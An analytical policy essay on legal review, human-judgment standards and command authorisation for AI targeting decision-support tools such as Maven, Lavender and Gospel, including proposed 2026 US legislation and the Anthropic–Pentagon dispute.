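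Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher on military decision-support systems, supports including these tools in Article 36 reviews. On the ICRC's humanitarian law blog (2022), she argues that states have already extended Article 36 beyond weapons. Her evidence includes cyber tools, which do not resemble conventional arms and may cause harm only through a chain of effects. Passive collection, such as cyber espionage, remains outside Article 36. According to the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague where she worked, she concludes that the choice of technology may influence offensive capability as much as the choice of weapons. For example, a force that goes from ten target nominations a day to a hundred will probably fight differently even with the same aircraft and bombs.

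Several positions lie between these two. The Netherlands and Switzerland have told other states that a targeting sensor needs review when a force buys it as part of a missile system, or as a critical component of one. Buchan calls this the "integral element" test. It would probably cover software that sends targets directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, but a separate program that ranks buildings might not be part of any weapon system.

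Buchan would require review of the separate program as a "means of warfare", a term he takes to cover equipment that is not itself a weapon but has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. By that test, Lavender and Gospel need review because they inform the choice of targets, even though humans make the final decision. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not need review. Buchan cites the legal scholar Damian Copeland and two colleagues in support.

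Klonowska reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds. She thinks such systems need review because they amount at least to a "method" of warfare, meaning a settled way of fighting, such as high-altitude bombing. In her view, however, an item needs review only if it meets all four of these conditions: it poses a challenge to applying the law of armed conflict, is integral to military decisions, significantly affects operations and contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

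The middle positions are more convincing than either extreme. Everyone agrees that reviewers should examine a missile's own sensor, which could mislabel a bus. The same mistake in a separate program is just as serious, even if an analyst clicks "confirm" before the missile is launched. Buchan's test also addresses the worry about spreadsheets, as long as reviewers apply it to a task rather than a product. For example, a language model informs the targeting process when it condenses intercepts for a target file, but not when it drafts a leave roster.

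The dispute over Article 36 is about whether a state must formally review decision-support tools. The duty to verify targets applies either way, so a commander still needs good grounds for relying on a tool's output. A state that reads Article 36 narrowly would therefore have to produce most of the evidence that a formal review requires.

### What a useful review would examine

Article 36 prescribes no method, so reviewers must decide what evidence to demand. They should first describe the intended task in words specific enough to test. "Supports targeting" is too vague, but with "marks vehicles in daytime drone video for an analyst to confirm", engineers know what to measure and lawyers know which legal decision the output will influence. Copeland's contribution to the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) proposes a functional approach for autonomous weapons. A focus on function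 suits decision support at least as well, since one product may do several jobs.

Reviewers also need to know where the training data came from, how old they are and who labelled them. Buchan warns that a system trained on incomplete, synthetic or biased data may behave unpredictably in new surroundings. Assaad and Dorsey add that no data set can fully capture a battlefield and no simulation can replicate one. A useful review would therefore list what nobody has tested. For example, if all the training images came from a desert, the approval should not extend to a port city by default.

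A single error rate can hide poor performance in some conditions. Suppose engineers test a vehicle detector on 1,000 images, 900 of them taken in clear daylight and 100 at dusk or in dust. It gets 18 of the clear images wrong (2%) and 20 of the others (20%). The overall error rate is only 3.8%, but a unit that operates mainly at dusk or in dust would face an error in about one image in five. The reviewers could approve the detector for clear daylight and require a second source in the other conditions, but only if the engineers report the two rates separately.

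A tool's interface can make a good model dangerous, for example by hiding uncertainty, or by letting users accept a suggestion with a click but requiring a written explanation to reject it. Reviewers who receive only the model's test scores have therefore not examined the tool that the analyst will use.

The tests should also match the pace of work the force expects. If a cell of three analysts receives 60 nominations an hour, each nomination gets three minutes of one analyst's time. A trial that gave analysts fifteen minutes per nomination would not show how well they perform with three. The reviewers could ask for a new trial at the expected pace, or approve the tool with a limit of 12 nominations an hour, the rate at which three analysts have fifteen minutes for each.

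Buchan thinks a strong test record that nobody can explain may be "more luck than judgement". That seems a little harsh, since a large and varied set of tests is real evidence, though only about conditions like those in the tests. An enemy can change those conditions on purpose. In Buchan's example, an attacker alters the look of a school bus so that the software takes it for a military vehicle.

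If the engineers cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan suggests strict conditions, such as limiting it to defensive use or stable surroundings, or requiring direct human control at all times. For a decision-support tool, requiring human control adds little unless the condition specifies what the human must check before accepting an output, because a human already makes the decision.

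### Tools that pass review and are still used unlawfully

Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review. They attribute the problem less to the systems' design than to how the Israeli military uses them. The speed and volume of target nominations make it harder to comply with the rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality, and a lawyer who examines only the software will not see this. Israel is not bound by Article 36, and states usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether either system was reviewed or what any review examined.

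A standard legal reply to such objections is that reviewers assess an item's normal or expected use and do not have to consider every possible misuse. A rifle passes review even though a soldier can murder someone with it. On this view, careless approval of AI nominations is a failure of command and has little to do with Article 36.

The reply holds for an officer who ignores the procedure once, but it is weaker for a target-generating system that a force buys for its speed. The force expects to use that system quickly and on a large scale, so reviewers should assess speed and scale as part of its normal use.

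Buchan gives the example of another Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", which tracks people to their homes, where attacks are more likely to succeed. Using it as intended therefore endangers families and neighbours. Buchan argues that reviewers should warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm and require them to estimate that harm carefully before each attack. Commanders should also have to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller munition.

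A review that set such conditions would answer part of Assaad and Dorsey's objection. It could not make a commander follow the conditions, and it will not change the targeting cell's work if only the legal office reads it.

### Which changes should reopen a review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods, but software changes all the time. Buchan would require a fresh review after a "material change". For example, lawyers would have to review a tool that defends a state's own networks again if programmers modified it to pursue attackers into theirs, but not an AI-enabled drone that engineers had made lighter to save fuel. Copeland and his colleagues favour review throughout a system's life, and Australia's 2024 guide to weapons reviews takes the same approach to autonomous weapons. A 2016 British Ministry of Defence document promises further review after "any change" in a system's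 use or capability, which sounds stricter than Buchan's test but also excludes changes that affect neither. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on cyber weapons for guidance on timing, since lawyers have already had to decide when changes to code require another review.

Australia's newer policy does not make clear whether a stand-alone decision-support tool, such as a program for ranking targets, may need an Article 36 review. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in March 2026, covers all the department's AI, from research to decommissioning, but its passage on Article 36 is about "AI in a weapon system". Personnel must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether a review is necessary and at what stages, "as required throughout the technology life cycle".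 The policy does not list retraining, an update or a new supplier as events that require another review.

Each AI capability has an Accountable Officer who could order a new legal review. This identifiable official must document and accept the capability's risks and limitations, and must communicate them before handing responsibility to the next officer. If the original approval relied on tests of one version of a model, the officer who accepts another version would be the natural person to order the new review.

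An article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum for professional discussion, proposes that the department publish an explicit requirement to review decision-support systems again when the underlying model is updated, retrained or replaced. It also suggests that units flag recommendations from a recently updated model. The flag would change what staff must record and whether they must examine a strike afterwards, but it would not stop the strike.

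Requiring legal review of every update would be hard to sustain, because a supplier may send small fixes every week. But nobody can tell whether an update is material without measuring its effect, and the overall error rate may not reveal it. Suppose the old version of a detector makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 test images, two of which are labeling a civilian bus as a troop carrier. The new version also makes 40 mistakes, but 15 of them are of this kind. The developer can truthfully report that accuracy is unchanged, even though the error that endangers bus passengers is more than seven times as common.

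A change of settings can matter as much as a new model. In the earlier example of a tool that screens 10,000 people, suppose staff keep the same model but lower the score needed for a flag, so that the tool flags 95% of the 200 targets and 6% of everyone else. It then finds 10 more targets but also flags 392 more people who are not targets, and the share of flags that are correct falls from about 48% to 24%.

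A sensible arrangement would be for engineers to repeat the original tests after any change to the model, its data or its settings, and for lawyers to return when the results or the use fall outside what they approved. Applied to common changes, that would give roughly the following:

| Change | Should the legal review reopen? |
|---|---|
| New map colours that leave the information and warnings equally visible | No |
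| Patch or retraining for the same task | Yes, if repeated tests show errors outside the approved limits |
| Lower score needed for a flag | Yes, if the new setting is outside the approved range |
| Use in a new region or against a new enemy | Yes, unless the original tests covered similar conditions |
| New underlying model or supplier | Yes, for every task that the model performs |
| New task, such as nominating targets instead of searching video | Yes, in full |
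| New treaty or other legal obligation | Yes, on the rules that have changed |

Maven is an example of a tool that took on a new task. Assaad and Dorsey describe how it began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool as operators experimented with it. They call this "intention creep" and argue that it calls for a fresh review. Lawyers can easily miss the change because there may be no delivery or contract to alert them, so somebody at the headquarters has to notice that analysts are using the software for something else.

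Buchan also holds that a state must review a system again when the state's legal obligations change, even if the system has not changed. A change in legal obligations could matter as much as any software update for a tool that may stay in service for decades.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how quickly a force may have to replace a model for reasons unrelated to its performance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used national-security versions of Claude since March 2025. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On 3 March Hegseth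 designated the company a supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, reports that the department's chief information officer ordered staff three days later to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the designation under one statute was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In the other case, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported on 25 September that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude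 in its systems posed a national-security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, but the appeals ruling stands until it acts.

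Neither court had to decide whether any targeting tool was lawful under the law of armed conflict. The dispute bears on legal review because a replacement language model in a system such as Maven may omit different information from a summary than the original model did. Even two versions from one supplier can behave differently. According to the California court, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, found in 2025 that the general commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. An intelligence analyst would want to know about such refusals before relying on a replacement.

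Reviewers should therefore reopen the review for every task that a new language model performs, but earlier tests of the separate vision models can stand. The 180-day removal deadline makes this harder, because a headquarters that wants to keep the tool running must also choose, install, test and review a replacement in that time.

Review also depends on who can change a model already in service. In April the D.C. Circuit asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models, or updates to them, before or after delivery. The California court found it undisputed that the company has no access once the government has deployed a model in a national-security system. This makes review easier because each new version has to be delivered, and the force can hold it back until the engineers have finished their tests. A model that the supplier runs and updates remotely would need a contract term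 requiring notice before any change.

Lawyers may have approved a tool partly on the basis of its contract. Anthropic's two limits were only contract terms, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. If reviewers had relied on the ban on lethal autonomous warfare to keep a human in the process, they would have to repeat the review once "any lawful use" replaced the ban, and write their own requirement for human involvement into the approval.

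### Keeping legal and ethical requirements apart

Assaad and Dorsey want reviews of military AI to go beyond Article 36 and include broader ethical considerations. Buchan argues that Article 36 requires only a legal assessment, and that others should decide whether a system is efficient, affordable, good policy or consistent with principles of responsible AI.

The strongest legal basis for including ethics in a review is the Martens Clause, a provision of the Protocol. It says that where no treaty covers a case, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers read the clause as a separate standard that every new weapon must meet. Buchan rejects that reading because states have not supported it, citing American and British statements, and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules.

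British practice mostly fits this separation. The Ministry of Defence sets its policy on human oversight of AI in JSP 936, separately from its weapons reviews. British reviewers also consider likely changes in the law, but Buchan regards this as a policy choice, probably meant to avoid spending money on weapons that a future treaty might ban. Australia's policy likewise lists lawfulness and "values-based principles" as separate requirements, although a system must meet both.

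Separating legal limits from ethical ones helps commanders, who need to know which limits their superiors can lift. For example, an approval might forbid using a scoring tool against people in their homes. If the ministry chose that limit on ethical grounds, a minister may lawfully change it during a war. If the reviewers imposed it because the tool cannot tell a fighter from his brother at the same address, a minister's approval does not remove the reason for the limit. An approval that mixes the two kinds of limit encourages people to treat all of them as negotiable.

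If the legal and policy assessments are separate, a busy force may skip the policy assessment once the lawyers have approved a system. Australia's requirement for both is a reasonable answer, provided that each condition in the approval is labelled as law or policy and listed with the person who can change it.

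## Rival standards for human judgment

A rule that "a human must approve each target" does little until someone defines what that human must know, do, and be able to stop. Governments and campaigners have written several standards for this, most of them during the debate over autonomous weapons. The standards use similar words but bind different people, and some do not apply to a program that only gives advice.

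### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes its central requirement, that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that humans must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. For example, an officer could study an area, conclude that only enemy armour is there, and release a weapon that picks out the tanks by itself.

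To support the formula, the directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces use it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need". The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver.

The directive covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, which leaves a gap for decision support. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and the directive covers software inside it that cues or ranks targets. A program that builds a target list on a headquarters computer is not a weapon system, so it needs neither round of approval, even if every aircraft in the campaign uses its list. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, set a standard of "appropriate levels of judgment and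 care" for all its uses of AI, but they don't require those approvals.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, as saying that extending the directive to planning tools would be a "big change".

The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Liang, Basumallik and colleagues, and Tan all wrote before that deadline and describe the 2023 text. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The order doesn't show that the directive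 has been revised, so a legal adviser should check which edition is in force before relying on the 2023 wording.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in 2013 through Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. Many campaigners and states favour it in UN talks. No treaty in force uses it as a test, so it binds a military only if that military's government adopts it. American officials have preferred "judgment" to "control" because a person can make a sound decision to launch a weapon that nobody steers afterwards.

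In a 2016 paper for the campaign group Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out what "meaningful human control" would require. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the setting in which it will operate. Humans should be able to judge and intervene in time, and somebody should be accountable for the result.

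The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two more abstract conditions in 2018. Under "tracking", a system must respond to the reasons that matter to the humans responsible for it. A program that keeps recommending the same attack on the fuel depot after a clinic opens next door fails this condition. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

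Both accounts suit decision support quite well, because they depend on what the human knows. Officials also use the phrase more loosely, to mean that some person approves each attack, which is a very weak requirement. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the military AI bills that senators introduced in May and June and finds that none defines meaningful human control comprehensively.

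### The British and NATO formulas

Britain's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person might supervise the weapon in real time or only set the limits within which it operates. In the policy's example, a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that fire faster than a sailor can react.

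That formula is about weapons, whereas JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, covers AI across the department and so applies to decision support too. It implements a set of ethical principles, two of which apply to a target list. The principle of responsibility requires the department to define how humans exercise control throughout a system's life, and the principle of understanding requires the relevant people to appropriately understand both the system and its outputs. An officer who relies on a ranked list of buildings is surely one of those people. How much the officer must understand depends on what the project team and the command consider appropriate.

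NATO's standard comes from the principles of responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy. The allies committed to develop and use AI applications "with appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to make human responsibility clear. The wording is almost identical to that of the Pentagon's 2020 principles. NATO's principles apply to AI applications in general, so they cover advisory tools. A separate principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments between governments, so an officer at a NATO headquarters must follow them only as far as orders or national policy require.

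NATO's strategy usefully adds "care" to "judgment", since an officer can make a real decision after almost no preparation. But it gives no more guidance on how much care is enough than the American directive gives on judgment.

### "Ultimate human responsibility"

Congress considered a newer formula in 2026 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. According to Liang, the Senate committee's text mostly follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes large parts of Kelly's.

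Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency". That person must be able to understand the weapon's operational context, to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, and to ensure compliance with the law. Training and the system's design are meant to make this possible.

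Unlike the 2023 directive, section 1647 covers some decision support. It applies to AI used in lethal targeting to help validate a target, decide to engage it, acquire it or work out how to attack it. This would clearly include a program that helps a validation board confirm that a depot is a lawful target. It may not include one that searches satellite images for possible depots and passes them to analysts, because that step ends before validation begins.

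A drafting problem makes the bill's scope less certain. The bill exempts several categories from its main duties, including "systems that are not weapon systems", and a supplier could argue that a targeting program belongs there. The better reading is that the exemption does not cover targeting tools, since it would otherwise cancel most of the bill's provisions on AI capabilities, and the exempted categories are introduced as a list of autonomous weapons. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

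The definition has a similar flaw because it explains ultimate human responsibility only "with respect to a weapon system", although the bill also requires it for AI capabilities that are not weapons. An officer reading a list of nominations would have to work out what it means to "supervise" or "terminate" advice.

### What section 1647 would require

Section 1647 would require the Secretary of Defense to ensure that systems and personnel meet its requirements. As far as practicable, a covered system must let operators supervise it and intervene, and must give them enough information about its status and "decision logic" to understand it. It must also keep records of target selection data and operators' actions so that others can review an engagement afterwards. Several of these duties apply only "when appropriate given system design". This qualification is odd because the law is meant to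 regulate that design. A developer who left out a way to intervene could argue that the design made intervention inappropriate.

Officials would verify each system before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding, with a legal review both times. Each verification would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant". The updated detector that mistook more buses for troop carriers might count as such a variant, but a separate clause would still require testing after later changes such as this update.

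The bill also sorts systems into two levels of risk, with different definitions for weapons and for other AI:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | A failure poses little or no risk to human life or safety | A failure poses moderate to high risk to human life or safety |
| AI capability | A failure poses little or no risk through compromised data or operational support | The system uses protected personal data, or its failure would severely affect the Pentagon's ability to carry out the system's mission |

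The bill's "levels of human judgment" measure how bad a failure would be. Neither level specifies how closely a person must examine an output. The main practical difference is in testing, where Level 2 systems must meet the full list of requirements and Level 1 systems only the relevant ones.

The definition for AI capabilities is also poorly suited to targeting because it does not mention civilian deaths. Suppose a program nominates 100 targets, 97 of them military positions and three of them family homes. A lawyer for the families would call this a severe mission failure. A programme manager might reply that the program did nearly everything the force bought it to do. A failure with moderate effects on the mission appears to fit neither level.

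The training provisions are more concrete. Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets manually, assessing threats and carrying out engagements, so they could still work when an AI system is unavailable or unreliable. They would also have a way to report concerns about a system or its interface without fear of reprisal. Just Security adds that the Senate bill requires training in how to question, override or disengage AI outputs.

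A central repository, modeled on aviation safety reporting, would collect incidents and near misses. Its most useful feature for decision support is the inclusion of cases in which an AI capability selected a target contrary to orders, even if nobody attacked the target. If an analyst rejects a nominated target because it is a school, a report of the rejection could warn other units that use the same software. The list of reportable incidents has no separate category for civilian harm or for excessive reliance on a tool, although "human-machine interaction failures" might cover the second.

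Section 1647 would prohibit using AI in the decision to launch a nuclear weapon and would limit how AI can be used to monitor people in the United States. It would also forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define that phrase, and this ban doesn't apply to advisory software. The section also states that it does not prevent rapid deployment of AI in a crisis or war, which is when most target lists are made.

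Section 1653, as Just Security describes it, is much shorter. It requires the Secretary to issue regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command and prevent any weapon from eliminating human responsibility. The regulations would help investigators determine who was in charge after a bad strike, but they would help less before the strike, because an officer can be fully accountable for a target list and know almost nothing about it.

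### The House proposal

Section 1524 of the House bill addresses decision support more directly than the Senate text does. It would order the Pentagon to update its policy, including Directive 3000.09, to cover systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists operational planning, target development, weapon selection and recommendations to engage among the covered uses. The House text would almost certainly cover the program that searches for depots, which the Senate text may not.

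The House asks for less once a system is covered. The Pentagon would have a year after enactment to write requirements on human responsibility, record-keeping, testing, training and intervention, and to sort systems into categories. Basumallik and colleagues note that the update would also have to include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and terminates a use of force. The Pentagon would decide what those people must know.

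The Senate bill prescribes detailed duties but only for tools used close to the attack, while the House bill covers the whole path to a decision but lets the department write the duties. Combining the House bill's scope with the Senate bill's rules on records and incidents would regulate decision-support tools better than either bill alone.

### The negotiated bill of December 2026

Congressional negotiators released a combined bill on 8 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) said it combined the committee's June bill with the version the House passed on 22 July. Zengerle (2026), in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say*, still described it as a bill on 9 December. As of that date, both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it before it could become law.

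It is unconfirmed whether sections 1647, 1653 and 1524 survived the negotiations, in whole or in part, and the committee's announcement does not list the bill's contents. Their inclusion in an earlier version is weak evidence that they survived, because Zengerle reports that the bill lost provisions on closer integration of the US and Israeli militaries. The opening titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contain a pilot program on data security for AI systems (section 234) and autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels (section 226). Neither heading mentions human judgment over targets, and the June provisions on that subject came from later titles.

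Section numbers change between drafts, so anyone checking the new bill should search for the wording instead. The House provision on AI-enabled systems, for example, appears to have been section 1513 in a House Armed Services subcommittee print before it became section 1524. Commanders should treat the duties described above as proposals until someone has compared the texts and the president has signed the bill.

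### One officer and 80 nominations

The formulas ask different things of the people who use AI:

| Formula | Whom it binds | Know | Do | Stop | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (2023 directive) | The Pentagon and its forces | Enough about the weapon and its surroundings to decide on its use | Decide how, when, where and why to use it | The weapon must end an engagement or consult the operator if it cannot keep to its limits | Only as part of a weapon |
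| Meaningful human control | Nobody, unless a government adopts it | The aim, the technology and the setting | Judge the attack in time | Intervene in time | Yes in principle, though most advocates discuss weapons |
| Context-appropriate human involvement and JSP 936 | The British defence ministry and its personnel | The system and its outputs, to an appropriate degree | Supervise, or set limits in advance | Depends on the context | The weapons formula does not; JSP 936 does |
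| Judgment and care | NATO allies, politically | The application, to an appropriate degree | Use judgment and care | Disengage or deactivate the system | Yes |
| Ultimate human responsibility (June Senate bill) | The Secretary of Defense, if enacted | The operational context and the system's decision logic | Supervise and ensure compliance with the law | Intervene in or end the use of force, if the design suits it | Yes, close to the attack |

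Suppose an officer authorized to approve attacks receives 80 target nominations from a separate targeting program. The screen shows a location, a label, a score and a two-line summary for each. The officer approves all 80 without opening the images, intercepts or reports behind them.

Directive 3000.09 does not cover the program, but it applies to the guided bombs that aircraft later drop. Each bomb hits a target that a human selected, as the directive requires of a semi-autonomous weapon. The officer's hasty approval is enough for the bombs to comply with the directive.

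The officer lacks accurate information about the setting of each attack, and so does not meet Roff and Moyes's standard for meaningful human control, but does meet the looser standard that some person must approve each attack.

The British and NATO standards give a less certain answer. The officer has not personally shown much understanding or care, but a headquarters could defend the procedure if its written rules assigned trained analysts to examine each file and the officer knew what they had checked and found. If nobody examined the files, it is hard to see what the officer understood about the outputs or what care anyone took.

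Because the Senate's definition uses the word "ability", the designers may have supplied everything it demands if the software let the officer open the source material with a click, even though the officer never clicked. The bill also requires the Secretary to ensure that personnel actually exercise appropriate levels of judgment, but it doesn't specify what level is appropriate for a list of 80. If the software hid the source material, an objection based on the requirement for sufficient information would be stronger. In either case, the required records should show investigators what the officer opened.

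The number of wrong targets the officer approves depends heavily on whether anyone has checked the nominations first. If all 80 come straight from the tool in the earlier screening example, where 48% of flags are correct, about 42 are wrong. If an analyst has first checked each one against an independent source, about five are wrong. In both cases, the officer approves all 80 without seeing the data.

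The officer needs to know whether someone independent examined each nomination, what evidence that person used and which doubts remain. This is a better test than whether the officer saw the raw data, because commanders have always approved targets from files that other people prepared, and few of them could interpret a radar image or an intercept in a foreign language. None of the five formulas directly requires this information. Even five wrong targets may be too many to approve as a batch, because the law requires precautions for each attack.

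### Flexible wording and its critics

Defenders of words like "appropriate" can argue that a single standard has to cover many kinds of systems. If a rule required ten minutes of human review for every target, a ship could not defend itself against missiles, yet ten minutes might be far too short for a house where a suspected fighter lives with his family. An officer could also let the ten minutes pass without reading the file.

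Statutes also become outdated quickly when the technology changes every few months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules, it could make them expire after one or two years so that lawmakers have to revisit them. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the service's former chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight". Bender also worries that controls could constrain useful tools, and expects the controls to be difficult to loosen as the tools improve.

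Critics reply that flexible wording can excuse almost any practice. According to Just Security, the bills don't specify how much time, information and independence operators need for their involvement to work as a safeguard. Reviewing 80 nominations takes 13 hours and 20 minutes at ten minutes each, or 40 minutes at 30 seconds each, and a headquarters under pressure could call either pace appropriate. Just Security cites reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, about ten times as many as they could process before Maven. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the same concern at a hearing in Washington in September.

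Giving commanders more information does not help if they don't have to act on it. According to reporting that Just Security cites, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and by July the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. If the reports are right, the commanders had the information they needed to stop the attack, so a standard that only required the system to display it would have made no difference.

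Independence is the easiest of the three to lose without noticing. Clark observes that conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise, who check each other as they work. One program may take over several of their jobs, and the officer at the end then sees a single recommendation without the disagreements those people would have raised. Keeping a human at the end of the process does not restore the checks they provided.

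The critics have the better case on decision support, because there is usually time to define the terms. Few headquarters have to approve a planned list of buildings within seconds, so the missile-defence example supports flexibility for a ship's weapons more than for decision support. The other Senate bills also show that lawmakers can be more specific without setting a number of minutes. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require additional human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. Senator Adam Schiff's would require a named, accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, and operators would have to assess whether outputs comply with the law. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also called for robust guardrails in the 2027 act.

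A law can reasonably let the armed forces choose the numbers, as long as it requires them to choose some. It could require each command to state in writing, for each task, how long a reviewer has, what the reviewer must see and who must be independent of whom. The command could then set seconds for a ship's missile defences and hours for a strike on a house, and an investigator could compare the officer's actions with a written standard.

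## What command must settle before an output is used

Legal reviewers decide whether a state may use a tool, usually once for each version and far from the headquarters that will rely on it. A commander must still decide whether to authorise a particular staff to use it for a particular task in a particular theatre, and may refuse even when the tool is lawful. For example, if reviewers have approved a vehicle detector for daytime drone video, a commander whose analysts arrived last week and whose sector has fog until noon has good reason to refuse it. However, a local order cannot permit a use that the reviewers have prohibited.

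Staff can often open a tool before anyone has authorised its use. The Marine Corps made Maven available to all its commands in October, but that did not settle which functions a given battalion may rely on. American policy favours wide access. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June order that also required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, calls for making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". When a unit had to request a tool, somebody had to explain what it was for. With general access, nobody has to explain that unless a commander asks.

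The closest American text to an authorisation scheme is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a Senate bill that Senator Gillibrand introduced on 2 June 2026 and that has not become law. It would class AI that supports lethal targeting, including target recommendation, as "high-consequence". The Pentagon could not use such an application in operations until an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs had determined in writing that it met eight requirements. These include realistic testing, legal review, documented limitations, fallback procedures and training. Congress would normally receive 15 days' notice identifying the accountable decision-makers. A commander would still have to approve the tool for the unit and the theatre, because an under secretary cannot know whether a particular brigade's staff have learned to use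 it.

### What the authorisation must fix

Suppose a division wants the detector to find fuel trucks in drone video. Its authorisation could fit on one page:

| Item | Sample entry | Existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Mark vehicles in drone video for an analyst to confirm | US and NATO AI principles: uses must be explicit and well defined |
| Excluded tasks | Identifying people, nominating targets, estimating civilian harm | No separate rule, but it follows from the duty to define uses |
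| Who approves use | The division's chief of operations | Australian Department of Defence: an identifiable Accountable Officer |
| Who decides on an output | The duty analyst accepts or rejects a detection; only the officer with engagement authority approves an attack | NATO targeting doctrine: the plan names who holds engagement authority |
| Training | A course on this detector and a test on local images | Australian Department of Defence: training in proportion to the risk |
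| Tested conditions | Clear daylight in the desert sector | British reliability principle: review of performance limits, particularly in new contexts |
| Fallback | Analysts search fewer video feeds by hand | Australian Department of Defence: provision for the risk of failure |
| Authority to suspend | Any shift leader may stop use; only the chief of operations may restart it | US and NATO AI principles: the ability to disengage or deactivate a system |

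If nobody lists the permitted tasks, users tend to try whatever the software offers. An analyst who has come to trust the software's vehicle labels may ask a language model in the same window which people nearby are armed, although nobody has tested the model on that question. Excluded tasks are therefore worth listing too, even though the existing rules require only defined uses.

The officer who approved the tool should be told when it goes wrong. Without such an officer, a supplier's warning about a faulty update may reach a project office in the capital but not the units using the tool. Britain has appointed responsible-AI officers in each component of its defence ministry, but a division in the field still needs someone closer to it to receive these warnings.

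Approving a tool and deciding whether to accept its outputs are separate jobs. If the order does not assign the second job, each officer may assume that another has examined the target, as could happen in the Link 16 example. Under the Australian policy, an Accountable Officer may delegate authority down the chain of command but remains accountable. An investigator can then start with the person who let the staff use the detector and the person who accepted the detection.

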